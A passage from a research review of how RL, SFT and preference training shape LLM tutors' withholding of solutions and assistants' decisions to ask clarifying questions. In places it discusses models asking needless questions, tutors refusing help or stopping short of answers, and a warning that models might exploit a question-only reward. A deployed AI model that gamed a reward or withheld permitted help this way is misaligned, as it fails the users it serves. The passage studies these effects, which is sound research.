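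The reward also included a bonus of 0.1 for ending the conversation before the turn limit, which encouraged the tutor to stop asking questions. Training used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which is too small to stop a model from dropping a behaviour that earns clearly less reward. The penalty also applied only to tutoring conversations, so it is unlikely to have protected the tutor's ability to solve problems on request.

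### What the tutors lost

For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model with SFT on about 14,000 conversations that the judge had accepted. They trained another with MDPO, a multi-turn version of DPO, on 36,000 pairs of better and worse conversations. They also tested a version of the tutor SocraticLM (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. GSM8K contains school word problems and MATH500 contains harder competition problems.

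| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.9 | 86.8 | 75.4 |
| Tutor trained with RL | 77.3 | 86.1 | 73.6 |
| Tutor trained with SFT | 79.3 | 79.5 | 66.0 |
| Tutor trained with MDPO | 78.0 | 87.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 67.2 | 89.3 | 81.2 |
| SocraticLM | 65.1 | 84.4 | 80.4 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and MATH500 has 500, so the RL tutor's drops of 0.7 and 1.8 points are each about nine problems, a difference chance could easily produce. The SFT tutor solved about 96 fewer problems on GSM8K and 47 fewer on MATH500. SocraticLM scored 4.9 points lower than its own starting model on GSM8K and 0.8 points lower on MATH500.

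The SFT tutor improved slightly on MMLU, where it only had to choose among listed options, but did worse on the tests that required a worked solution. It may have become worse at carrying out the steps or learned to stop before finishing them.

The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) cites a study by Sonkar and colleagues in which training a model on tutoring dialogues also harmed its factual accuracy, truthfulness and common sense. A habit of withholding solutions would not obviously explain those losses.

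*From Solver to Tutor* (2026) reports a trade-off across modern models between solving problems and teaching well. But comparing models doesn't show that training for one skill harms the other, and there are exceptions. In tests by Macina and colleagues, Google's tutoring model LearnLM-1.5-Pro solved 94% of the word problems, the best score of the eight models, and tied for the best score on guiding a student.

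### Testing the claim of no degradation

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues conclude that their RL method does not degrade problem-solving. The results for the model in the table above support this, but that model was a version trained with a reward of −1 for any rejected conversation, however well the student did. It gave away far fewer solutions than the untrained model (5.3% against 29.3%), but the student improved only slightly more with it (12.6 points against 11.3).

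The researchers tested other versions on MathTutorBench, which measures problem-solving with the same 1,319 GSM8K problems. Its guidance scores are the share of comparisons in which a scoring model rates the tutor's next message above a human teacher's. One prompt is only a request for a useful and caring reply, while the other gives instructions on how to teach.

| Model | Problem-solving | Guidance, simple prompt | Guidance, detailed prompt |
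|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| SFT | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| MDPO | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| RL, λ = 0 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| RL, λ = 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| RL, λ = 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The RL tutors with a penalty lost 8 and 4 points. The standard error of such a difference is about 1.4 points, so either loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The loss at λ = 0.75 is close to the SFT tutor's loss of 10. The claim of no degradation therefore holds for one version of the RL tutor, but not for the two with a penalty.

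The less often one of these three RL tutors gave away solutions in its own test conversations, the worse it did at problem-solving. The rates of giving away solutions were 89.5% at λ = 0, 15.1% at λ = 1.25 and 10.6% at λ = 0.75. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if reluctance to give solutions carried over into the problem-solving test. If the λ = 0.75 tutor gave no final answer to 9% of the problems and was as accurate as before on the rest, it would score 0.91 × 0.87 = 0.79, which matches the published figure.

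The test's prompt may encourage this, because it begins "You are a helpful math tutor" before asking for a solution. SocraticLM's scores are the best evidence that the way a problem is posed matters. SocraticLM lost 4.9 points on GSM8K in the test by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, but 15 points (from 0.88 to 0.73) on the same problems in MathTutorBench. Its starting model scored about the same in both. If both groups tested the same release of SocraticLM, as seems likely, about 10 of the 15 points depended on how the researchers posed and marked the problems. Some of those points may have been lost because of formatting, since MathTutorBench expects the answer after the words "Final answer".

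The comparison between SFT and RL has another weakness. The SFT learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times that of RL, and SFT made about 875 updates against 300. With an Adam-type optimiser, each update moves a weight by very roughly the learning rate, so SFT could have moved the weights more than 100 times as far. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models that had learned the new task equally well. Here the SFT tutor had learned more than the RL tutors by one measure of guidance (0.64 with the simple prompt) and less by the other.

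MDPO kept the model's problem-solving intact, but this doesn't show that the method protects that skill, because training left the model almost unchanged as a tutor. Its guidance scores match the starting model's, and it gave away solutions slightly more often, in 35.6% of conversations. Its learning rate was the lowest of the three, at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

### When the reward ignores telling

Macina, Kapur and Sachan trained larger tutors with RL in *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026). Their 27B model became a better tutor and kept its problem-solving accuracy on MathTutorBench, so a model can learn to withhold solutions without losing its ability to find them.

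They also changed how the reward measured learning. The student takes its final test on a new version of the problem and can see only its own earlier messages, not the tutor's, so telling it the answer brings no advantage. Two further rules penalise any conversation in which the tutor makes a false statement or gives away the solution.

Without those two rules, a 4B tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, against 31% with them. The student's learning gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25 on a scale where 1 means full marks after the lesson. The earlier equation for the odds of asking predicts that training won't change those odds when asking and telling earn equal reward. Consistent with this, the tutor kept much of its original tendency to tell.

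After training, the 27B tutor completely stopped asking the student to work independently, which had been useful. Macina, Kapur and Sachan explain that the benefits of asking this appear over several problems, while each training conversation covered only one. The questions-only Questioner's training had a similar gap, since the training never reached an answer.

### Mixing teaching with problem-solving

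Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the loss by adding worked problems to the training data. They had GPT-4 play a teacher, a student and a "Dean" who corrected the teacher. This produced 35,000 conversations in which the teacher guides the student with questions. They then fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6b, a small Chinese model.

The full recipe trains the model first on the conversations, then on a set of worked problems about a tenth as large. Each kind of data has its own instruction to distinguish the two tasks. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K and MAWPS, a second set of word problems. For the teaching score, people compared each model's replies with GPT-4's, and 0.5 means equally good.

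| Training | GSM8K | MAWPS | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ChatGLM3-6b) | 62.4 | 79.8 | 0.11 |
| Full recipe | 60.6 | 81.4 | 0.62 |
| No worked problems | 31.2 | 70.1 | 0.58 |
| Both kinds of data in one stage | 15.9 | 64.6 | 0.54 |
| No separate instructions | 32.0 | 62.5 | 0.02 |

Training on conversations alone halved the GSM8K score, and a modest number of worked problems brought it almost all the way back. The model may have kept the ability but stopped using it, which would explain the quick recovery. However, the worked problems came from the same two collections as the tests, so the model may have relearned the skill instead. Training ChatGLM3-6b on the same worked problems without the conversations would show how much they raise the score by themselves.

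In the fourth row, mixing both kinds of data in a single stage gave a lower GSM8K score than leaving out the worked problems, which suggests that including some answers in the data is not always enough. STaR-GATE also trained on questions and answers together, but successfully. Its answers came from the model itself and followed directly from the questions, whereas SocraticLM's worked problems were a separate task with solutions from a dataset. Either difference might matter, but Liu and colleagues did not test them.

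Separate instructions mattered most for teaching. Without them, the last stage trained the model to solve problems under the same instruction that had earlier called for guidance, and its teaching score fell almost to zero. Its problem-solving was also poor, so it had not simply switched from teaching to solving problems.

### Deciding whether to step in

A tutoring model can also ask too many questions while tutoring. *DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026) gives an example in which a student has to find the cost of copying and binding a manuscript, including tax. The student correctly answers 270, but SocraticLM suggests that the student has left out the tax and keeps prompting. When the student shows the working and reaches 270 again, SocraticLM suggests there may be another mistake. It accepts the answer only when the student gives it a third time. Zara's experience was similar, except that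 Zara was waiting for advice rather than confirmation.

Their system, DICE, first chooses one of six actions and only then writes a message. One action is to accept the student's reply and move on, and the other five are kinds of help, such as correcting arithmetic or giving a hint. To judge whether help is worthwhile, they define its intervention value:

IV(situation, action) = E[progress after the action] − E[progress after accepting]

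They estimate both averages by letting a simulated student continue several times and having a judge score each continuation 0, 0.5 or 1. By this measure, nearly half of the interventions in the training data either didn't help or did harm. Pal and colleagues attribute this to annotators of such data seeing the correct solution, which makes stepping in always look justified.

Training then weights each example of help by its intervention value, or by zero if the value is negative, and gives full weight to examples of accepting. Because the estimates may be wrong, a reverse-KL penalty keeps the choice of action close to that of an earlier policy trained by ordinary SFT. That earlier policy has the bias the researchers want to remove, so a penalty that is too strong would preserve it.

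One version of DICE also subtracts 0.25 from the log probability of every kind of help, so the tutor steps in only when a kind of help is at least 1.28 (e^0.25) times as probable as accepting.

On single problems, SocraticLM stepped in needlessly 19% of the time and a prompted tutor 49%, while the three versions of DICE did so at most 2% of the time. But DICE still accepted wrong replies in 34–39% of cases. A tutor trained on human teachers' conversations accepted only 13% but helped needlessly 67% of the time. When the same student had 20 turns to work through three problems of increasing difficulty, DICE with the 0.25 cost got the student through all three in 56% of sessions, against 38% for SocraticLM. This version also used a separate check on the student's answer, which reduced the share of sessions where it accepted a wrong final answer from 29% to zero.

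Pal and colleagues use "capability" to mean knowing what to say to a student. They did not test whether training changed how well the tutor itself solves mathematics problems. Their results show that a model can produce good guidance and still be bad at deciding when to give it.

### Tutors that stop guiding

Tutors can also have the opposite problem and stop withholding answers. In *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026) study what they call scaffolding collapse, in which a tutor begins by asking questions but hands over the solution when a student keeps pressing for it.

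SocraticLM collapsed in 89 of 100 mathematics conversations of up to 16 turns, the RL tutor of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues in 42, and a tutor trained with the new method in 32. With this many conversations, the gap between 42 and 32 could be due to chance. The new method combines SFT, a preference loss and a penalty on internal representations. The penalty applies when the model's representations of guiding and of giving in move closer together than they were in an earlier, frozen copy. The new method's tutor was excessively defensive in only 2% of conversations, so it rarely resisted pressure by refusing to help.

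These tutors had access to the reference solution, so a collapse shows that a few turns of conversation can undo the reluctance to answer, but not whether the tutor could have solved the problem itself.

How often a tutor gives away the solution also depends heavily on the test. When Macina, Kapur and Sachan retested the 2025 RL tutor with their own setup and judge, it gave away the solution in 83% of conversations. Its starting model, before RL training, did so in 93%, whereas Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had measured 29.3% for that same model.

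## Learning when to ask and when to answer

The tutoring rewards penalise a model for answering too soon. An ordinary assistant needs a reward that favours asking when the user has left something out and answering when they have said enough. Such a reward should not push the model to ask Zara another question once she has replied in full, even without KL regularisation to keep it close to an earlier model.

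### Models that ask too little

Most assistants ask too few questions, the opposite of the Questioner's fault. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people in emotional support, English lessons and charity appeals. For each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, a model wrote its own version from the same conversation history, and GPT-4 classified both. In emotional support, people asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of messages and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%. People asked for clarification in 3.1% of messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

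To find the cause, the researchers trained Mistral 7B with SFT and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of preferences between replies. They tested ten checkpoints from each stage. The model's agreement with people about when to ask showed no trend during SFT but fell steadily during DPO. The preference data may explain the fall, since 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

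This is better evidence about when the models ask questions than about how many they ask. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of the SFT model's messages to 16.0% of the DPO model's, and clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, but neither change is clearly larger than the sampling error.

Prompting GPT-3.5 to ask more raised its follow-up questions to 42.3% of messages, far above the human rate, but their timing still matched human timing poorly.

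### Judging a question by the turns that follow

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, attribute models' tendency to answer rather than ask to the way raters compare responses. A rater usually sees the conversation history and two candidates for the next message. A clarifying question looks unfinished beside a complete answer, even if that answer misinterprets what many users meant.

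Their remedy is to continue the conversation before anyone chooses between a clarifying question and a direct answer. For a factual question with several accepted answers, they simulate one user for each answer. Each simulated user replies to the clarifying question, the model answers, and the clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. A direct answer is scored the same way, except that all the users receive the same answer. Ties go to the direct answer.

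Suppose half the people who ask about "football" mean the American game and half mean soccer. The best direct answer scores 0.5, while a question that separates the two groups can score 1. If everyone means soccer and the model knows the answer, asking and answering both score 1, and the tie rule favours answering.

The researchers trained models on these preferences with DPO. The table shows F1 in per cent, which measures how well the model's answers match the ones users expected.

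| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, ordinary preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, future-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, future-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Looking ahead improved the questions by 4 to 6 points over ordinary preferences, but it did much less for the decision to ask. The Llama-2 model that could choose answered 44% of requests directly. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. A separate classifier matched the labels 59.0% of the time, but F1 was slightly lower, at 23.9%, when the classifier made the decisions. Human labels may be the wrong target, since a question helps only if the model can use the reply.

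Always asking also raised Llama-2's F1 on unambiguous requests from 25.4% to 38.3%, even though these have only one accepted answer. Some of that gain may come from hints in the simulated replies, because GPT-4 was given the expected answer when it wrote them. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the options without stating it.

In these experiments, one model asked the question and a second model answered after the reply, so training one could not harm the other. Better labels had improved the questions, but the two skills still interfered with each other when they shared weights. When Zhang and colleagues merged the two models' weight changes into a single model, F1 fell by 4.1 points for Llama-2, 1.9 for Llama-3 and 2.5 for Gemma.

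### Separate rewards for what to ask and when

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes CIGAsk, a September 2026 system that rewards the content of a question and the decision to ask it separately. In its main test, a Qwen2.5-7B model answers questions about company accounts. A user might ask for the operating loss carryforward when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. GPT-4o plays the user and is told which year the user means. The Qwen model can ask up to three questions before it answers.

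The first reward, between 0 and 1, measures how well the final answer overlaps with the correct one. The second scores each question by the information in the reply:

gain = ln p_frozen(correct answer | history with the reply) − ln p_frozen(correct answer | history without the reply)

Suppose the frozen model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.3 before the user says "2019" and 0.9 afterwards. The gain in log-probability is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. If the model had asked for "more context" and the user had repeated the request, the gain would be about zero. Unlike STaR-GATE, which scores a whole conversation, this reward scores each question separately.

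The third reward depends on whether the training data label the request as ambiguous:

| Request | Model asks at least once | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The paper calls this bonus asymmetric because answering a clear request directly earns nothing extra. But GRPO compares only samples for the same request, so only the difference between the bonuses for asking and answering matters. This difference favours asking by 0.6 on ambiguous requests and answering by 0.3 on clear ones, where a symmetric bonus would have favoured answering by 0.6. The asymmetry therefore halves the incentive to avoid needless questions, and asking about a clear request still earns more reward than answering directly if it raises the answer's score by more than 0.3.

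The information reward should have little direct effect on whether the model asks. CIGAsk subtracts the average reward over all the questions in the group from each question's reward, so the rewards for better questions and the penalties for worse ones cancel out. This teaches the model to prefer some questions to others without favouring asking over answering.

Training runs with parts of the reward removed fit this analysis. Selectivity is the rate of asking on ambiguous requests minus the rate on clear ones, so a model that always or never asks scores zero. The answer score is F1, given as a percentage.

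| Rewards besides the answer score | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and bonus | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% | 61.3 |
| Bonus only | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% | 59.6 |
| Information only | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% | 13.5 |
| Neither | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 5.2 |

The bonus accounts for nearly all the selectivity. The information reward adds about 5 points to the answer score with or without the bonus. However, each row is a single training run, and runs seem to vary. A bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.3 gave an answer score of 70.2, lower than with no bonus.

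Selectivity also doesn't show how often users get needless questions. Only 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous. At that proportion, the full model would ask roughly 36 questions per 100 requests, 22 of them on clear requests. The same method did far better on Gemma-2-9B, which asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones. It would ask roughly 16 questions per 100 requests, fewer than three of them on clear requests.

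The frozen model matters here because it calculates the information reward. When the researchers used the current model instead, the answer score fell to 60.7 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. They attribute this to the reward drifting when the model being trained also does the scoring.

The bonus would not directly fix Zara's problem. It depends only on whether the model asks at least once, so after a first justified question, asking a second does not reduce it. In CIGAsk, the limit of three questions and the reward for the final answer keep conversations short. For longer interviews, a trainer would need to penalise each question or label whether the request is still ambiguous after each reply. This labelling is easy when the only missing fact is a year, but Zara's request for advice has no clear point at which it stops being ambiguous.

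### Stopping too early

Decision theory offers a rule that needs no labels. The value of a question is

value = E[ best outcome after the reply ] − best outcome now

and the model should ask as long as this value exceeds the cost to the user. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, built a training method on this idea for image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs and removed between 1 and 15 details from each. A simulated user knew the full description. Qwen3-8B asked questions and then wrote its own description, and the reward was the share of missing details that this description recovered.

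Training greatly improved the model's questions. The model recovered 78.2% of the missing details when it was allowed one question for each, up from 27.7% before training. It recovered 13.6% when it was allowed no questions, about the same as before training (14.8%), so better guessing does not explain the gain.

The trained model did worse when it could decide when to stop asking questions. It could ask up to twice as many questions as there were missing details, but with a patient user it asked about 6.7 on average instead of 8.6. Another version, trained with simulated users who might end the conversation at any point, asked about 3.8. Across the two versions and both kinds of user, the share of recovered details fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

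This is probably because training fixed the number of questions. The model has separate prompts for asking, deciding whether to continue and writing the description, and training never applied the reward to the decision to continue. It also never applied the reward to the Questioner's final response. Because the prompts share weights, learning to ask still affected the decision to continue. When given the choice, the untrained model rarely asked anything, while the trained one asked several questions. This time the effect was useful, but it did not go far enough.

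Pranav M R and colleagues also tested the model with 76 people, who tried to recreate a photograph they could see. Similarity to the photograph rose more between the first and final images with the trained model (by 0.016, against 0.009). People answered 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, though each question was about 21 words longer. The study shows that the questions were useful to real people, but it did not test when the model would stop asking, because the participants decided that.

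### Rewards for whole conversations

A trainer can also let the rest of the conversation determine the value of both acts. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a message by simulating what might follow it:

reward = E[ score of the final result − min(λ × tokens, 1) + rating of interactivity ]

The average is over simulated continuations of the conversation, λ sets how heavily length is penalised, and a language model supplies the rating. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply gives the code at once but wrongly assumes that the user wants common words removed. Another first asks which splitting method to use. The code was rated higher for immediate helpfulness, but the question scored much higher once the simulation included the next two or three turns.

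Training Llama-3.1-8B this way raised its accuracy on mathematics conversations from 11.0% to 16.5% and the share of working programs from 9.3% to 13.0%. With a prompt encouraging questions instead, the figures were 12.5% and 11.0%. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time taken by 10.4% compared with the original model. One participant complained that the assistant had asked for information they had already given, as happened to Zara.

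The drawback of this training shows up on Abg-CoQA, a test with both ambiguous and clear questions about a text. The last row is for a reasoning model from *Reasoning While Asking* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 9.6% | 6.7 |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% | 25.2 |
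| Reasoning model trained to ask | 49.5% | 29.5% | 20.0 |

On Abg-CoQA, CollabLLM improved Llama's choice between asking and answering by 36.6 points for ambiguous requests and worsened it by 18.1 points for clear ones. If failing to ask a needed question is as bad as asking a needless one, the training helps overall only when more than a third of requests are ambiguous. In Abg-CoQA, about 22% are. A wrong guess may well be worse for the user than a needless question, which would lower that threshold.

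### Reasoning models that ask mid-task

The reasoning model in the table can pause its reasoning to ask the user questions. Chen and colleagues first trained it with SFT on reasoning texts where another model had inserted questions at the points of greatest uncertainty. This lowered accuracy on mathematics conversations from 15.2% to 9.7%. RL with a simulated user then raised accuracy to 32.7%, so learning the form of a question lowered accuracy until the model also learned how to use the replies.

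The model gets a reward for a correct answer and a bonus of up to the same size for asking a helpful question. The bonus is largest after one question and shrinks with each further one, reaching zero at the limit of five. When trained with only the helpfulness part of the reward, the model asked more questions. With only the efficiency part, it answered too soon and its accuracy fell to 25.1%. As published, the formula gives a higher reward for a correct answer after one helpful question than for an immediate correct answer, which could explain why the model asks for clarification on 29.5% of the clear questions in Abg-CoQA.

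The same study tested a STaR-GATE model, which solved 1.8% of the mathematics problems, while an ordinary model specialised in mathematics solved 21.3%. The gap may not mean that the STaR-GATE model had collapsed into asking questions, because it used 4.2 of the five permitted turns, close to the ordinary model's 3.9, and a general model might do badly at competition problems anyway.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to repeating the questions-only experiment, but with RL instead of SFT. It rewards only the format and quality of the model's questions, not task completion, and uses no KL penalty. After training, Qwen2.5-7B completed 46.2% of simulated travel and restaurant bookings, up from 25.6%, and took fewer turns. A model that only asked questions could not have completed a booking, so rewarding questions alone does not always stop a model from acting. On-policy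 training may have prevented that here. Acikgoz and colleagues warn that their reward does not discourage needless questions and that models might exploit this in other settings.

### Answer quality and the simulated user

Rewarding a model for its choice between asking and answering can partly replace a KL penalty, provided that the training conversations include full replies. CIGAsk gives an explicit bonus for answering clear requests, while CollabLLM favours such answers through the final result of simulated future turns.

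Neither protects kinds of answer that the reward doesn't score. CIGAsk rewards short answers, often a single figure from a table, and a model could earn that reward while getting worse at writing a page of interview advice. The available tests are reassuring but narrow. When told to answer directly, CIGAsk's model scored 56.2 on a trivia test, compared with 54.0 for the original model, and the reasoning model's MMLU score barely changed, from 60.1% to 60.2%. Both models were also trained with a KL penalty, so we can't tell from these results whether the rewards alone would have preserved these skills. SpeakRL and the image-description model had no such penalty, but their published tests cover only the kind of task they were trained on.

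The two methods combine easily, because a KL penalty need not prevent the model from learning when to ask. Suppose a model starts with a 0.90 probability of answering, and the penalty has a weight of 0.08, as in CIGAsk. If we ignore GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the earlier formula for the optimum gives a 0.997 probability of answering a clear request, where asking lowers the reward by 0.3, and a 0.005 probability of answering an ambiguous one, where asking raises it by 0.6. The penalty would still discourage changes to the wording of the answers, as long as the trainer measures it on conversations that contain answers.

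All these rewards also depend on the simulated user. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced GPT-4o as the user in CIGAsk's training, the results barely changed (an answer score of 78.3 and selectivity of 63.6). With Qwen2.5-3B, they fell to 67.7 and 33.2. In a check of eight ambiguous requests, the 7B user's replies matched its assigned intent every time, but the 3B user's did so only once. When asked which period it meant, for example, the 3B user said fiscal year 2019 instead of the first to the second quarter. The model learns that asking is useless because even a good question gets little or no reward when the reply is wrong.

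A very capable simulated user can distort the results in the other direction. The reasoning model scored 25.6% on trivia questions with a small model as the user and 45.5% with GPT-4o-mini, which scores 81.4% on the same test alone. GPT-4o-mini was probably supplying knowledge as well as clarifying the questions, and a person who needs the answer could not supply that knowledge.

Simulated users can also be too cooperative. Pranav M R and colleagues told theirs to give one detail at a time, but 31% of its replies to the trained model contained two or more of the missing details. Nearly all of these were on the topic of the question, so the model had mostly learned to ask broad questions. Such questions still worked with real people, who wrote longer replies to them. A simulated Zara who patiently answers everything would be more misleading, because the model could ask her a second round of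 questions without penalty unless the trainer added one.
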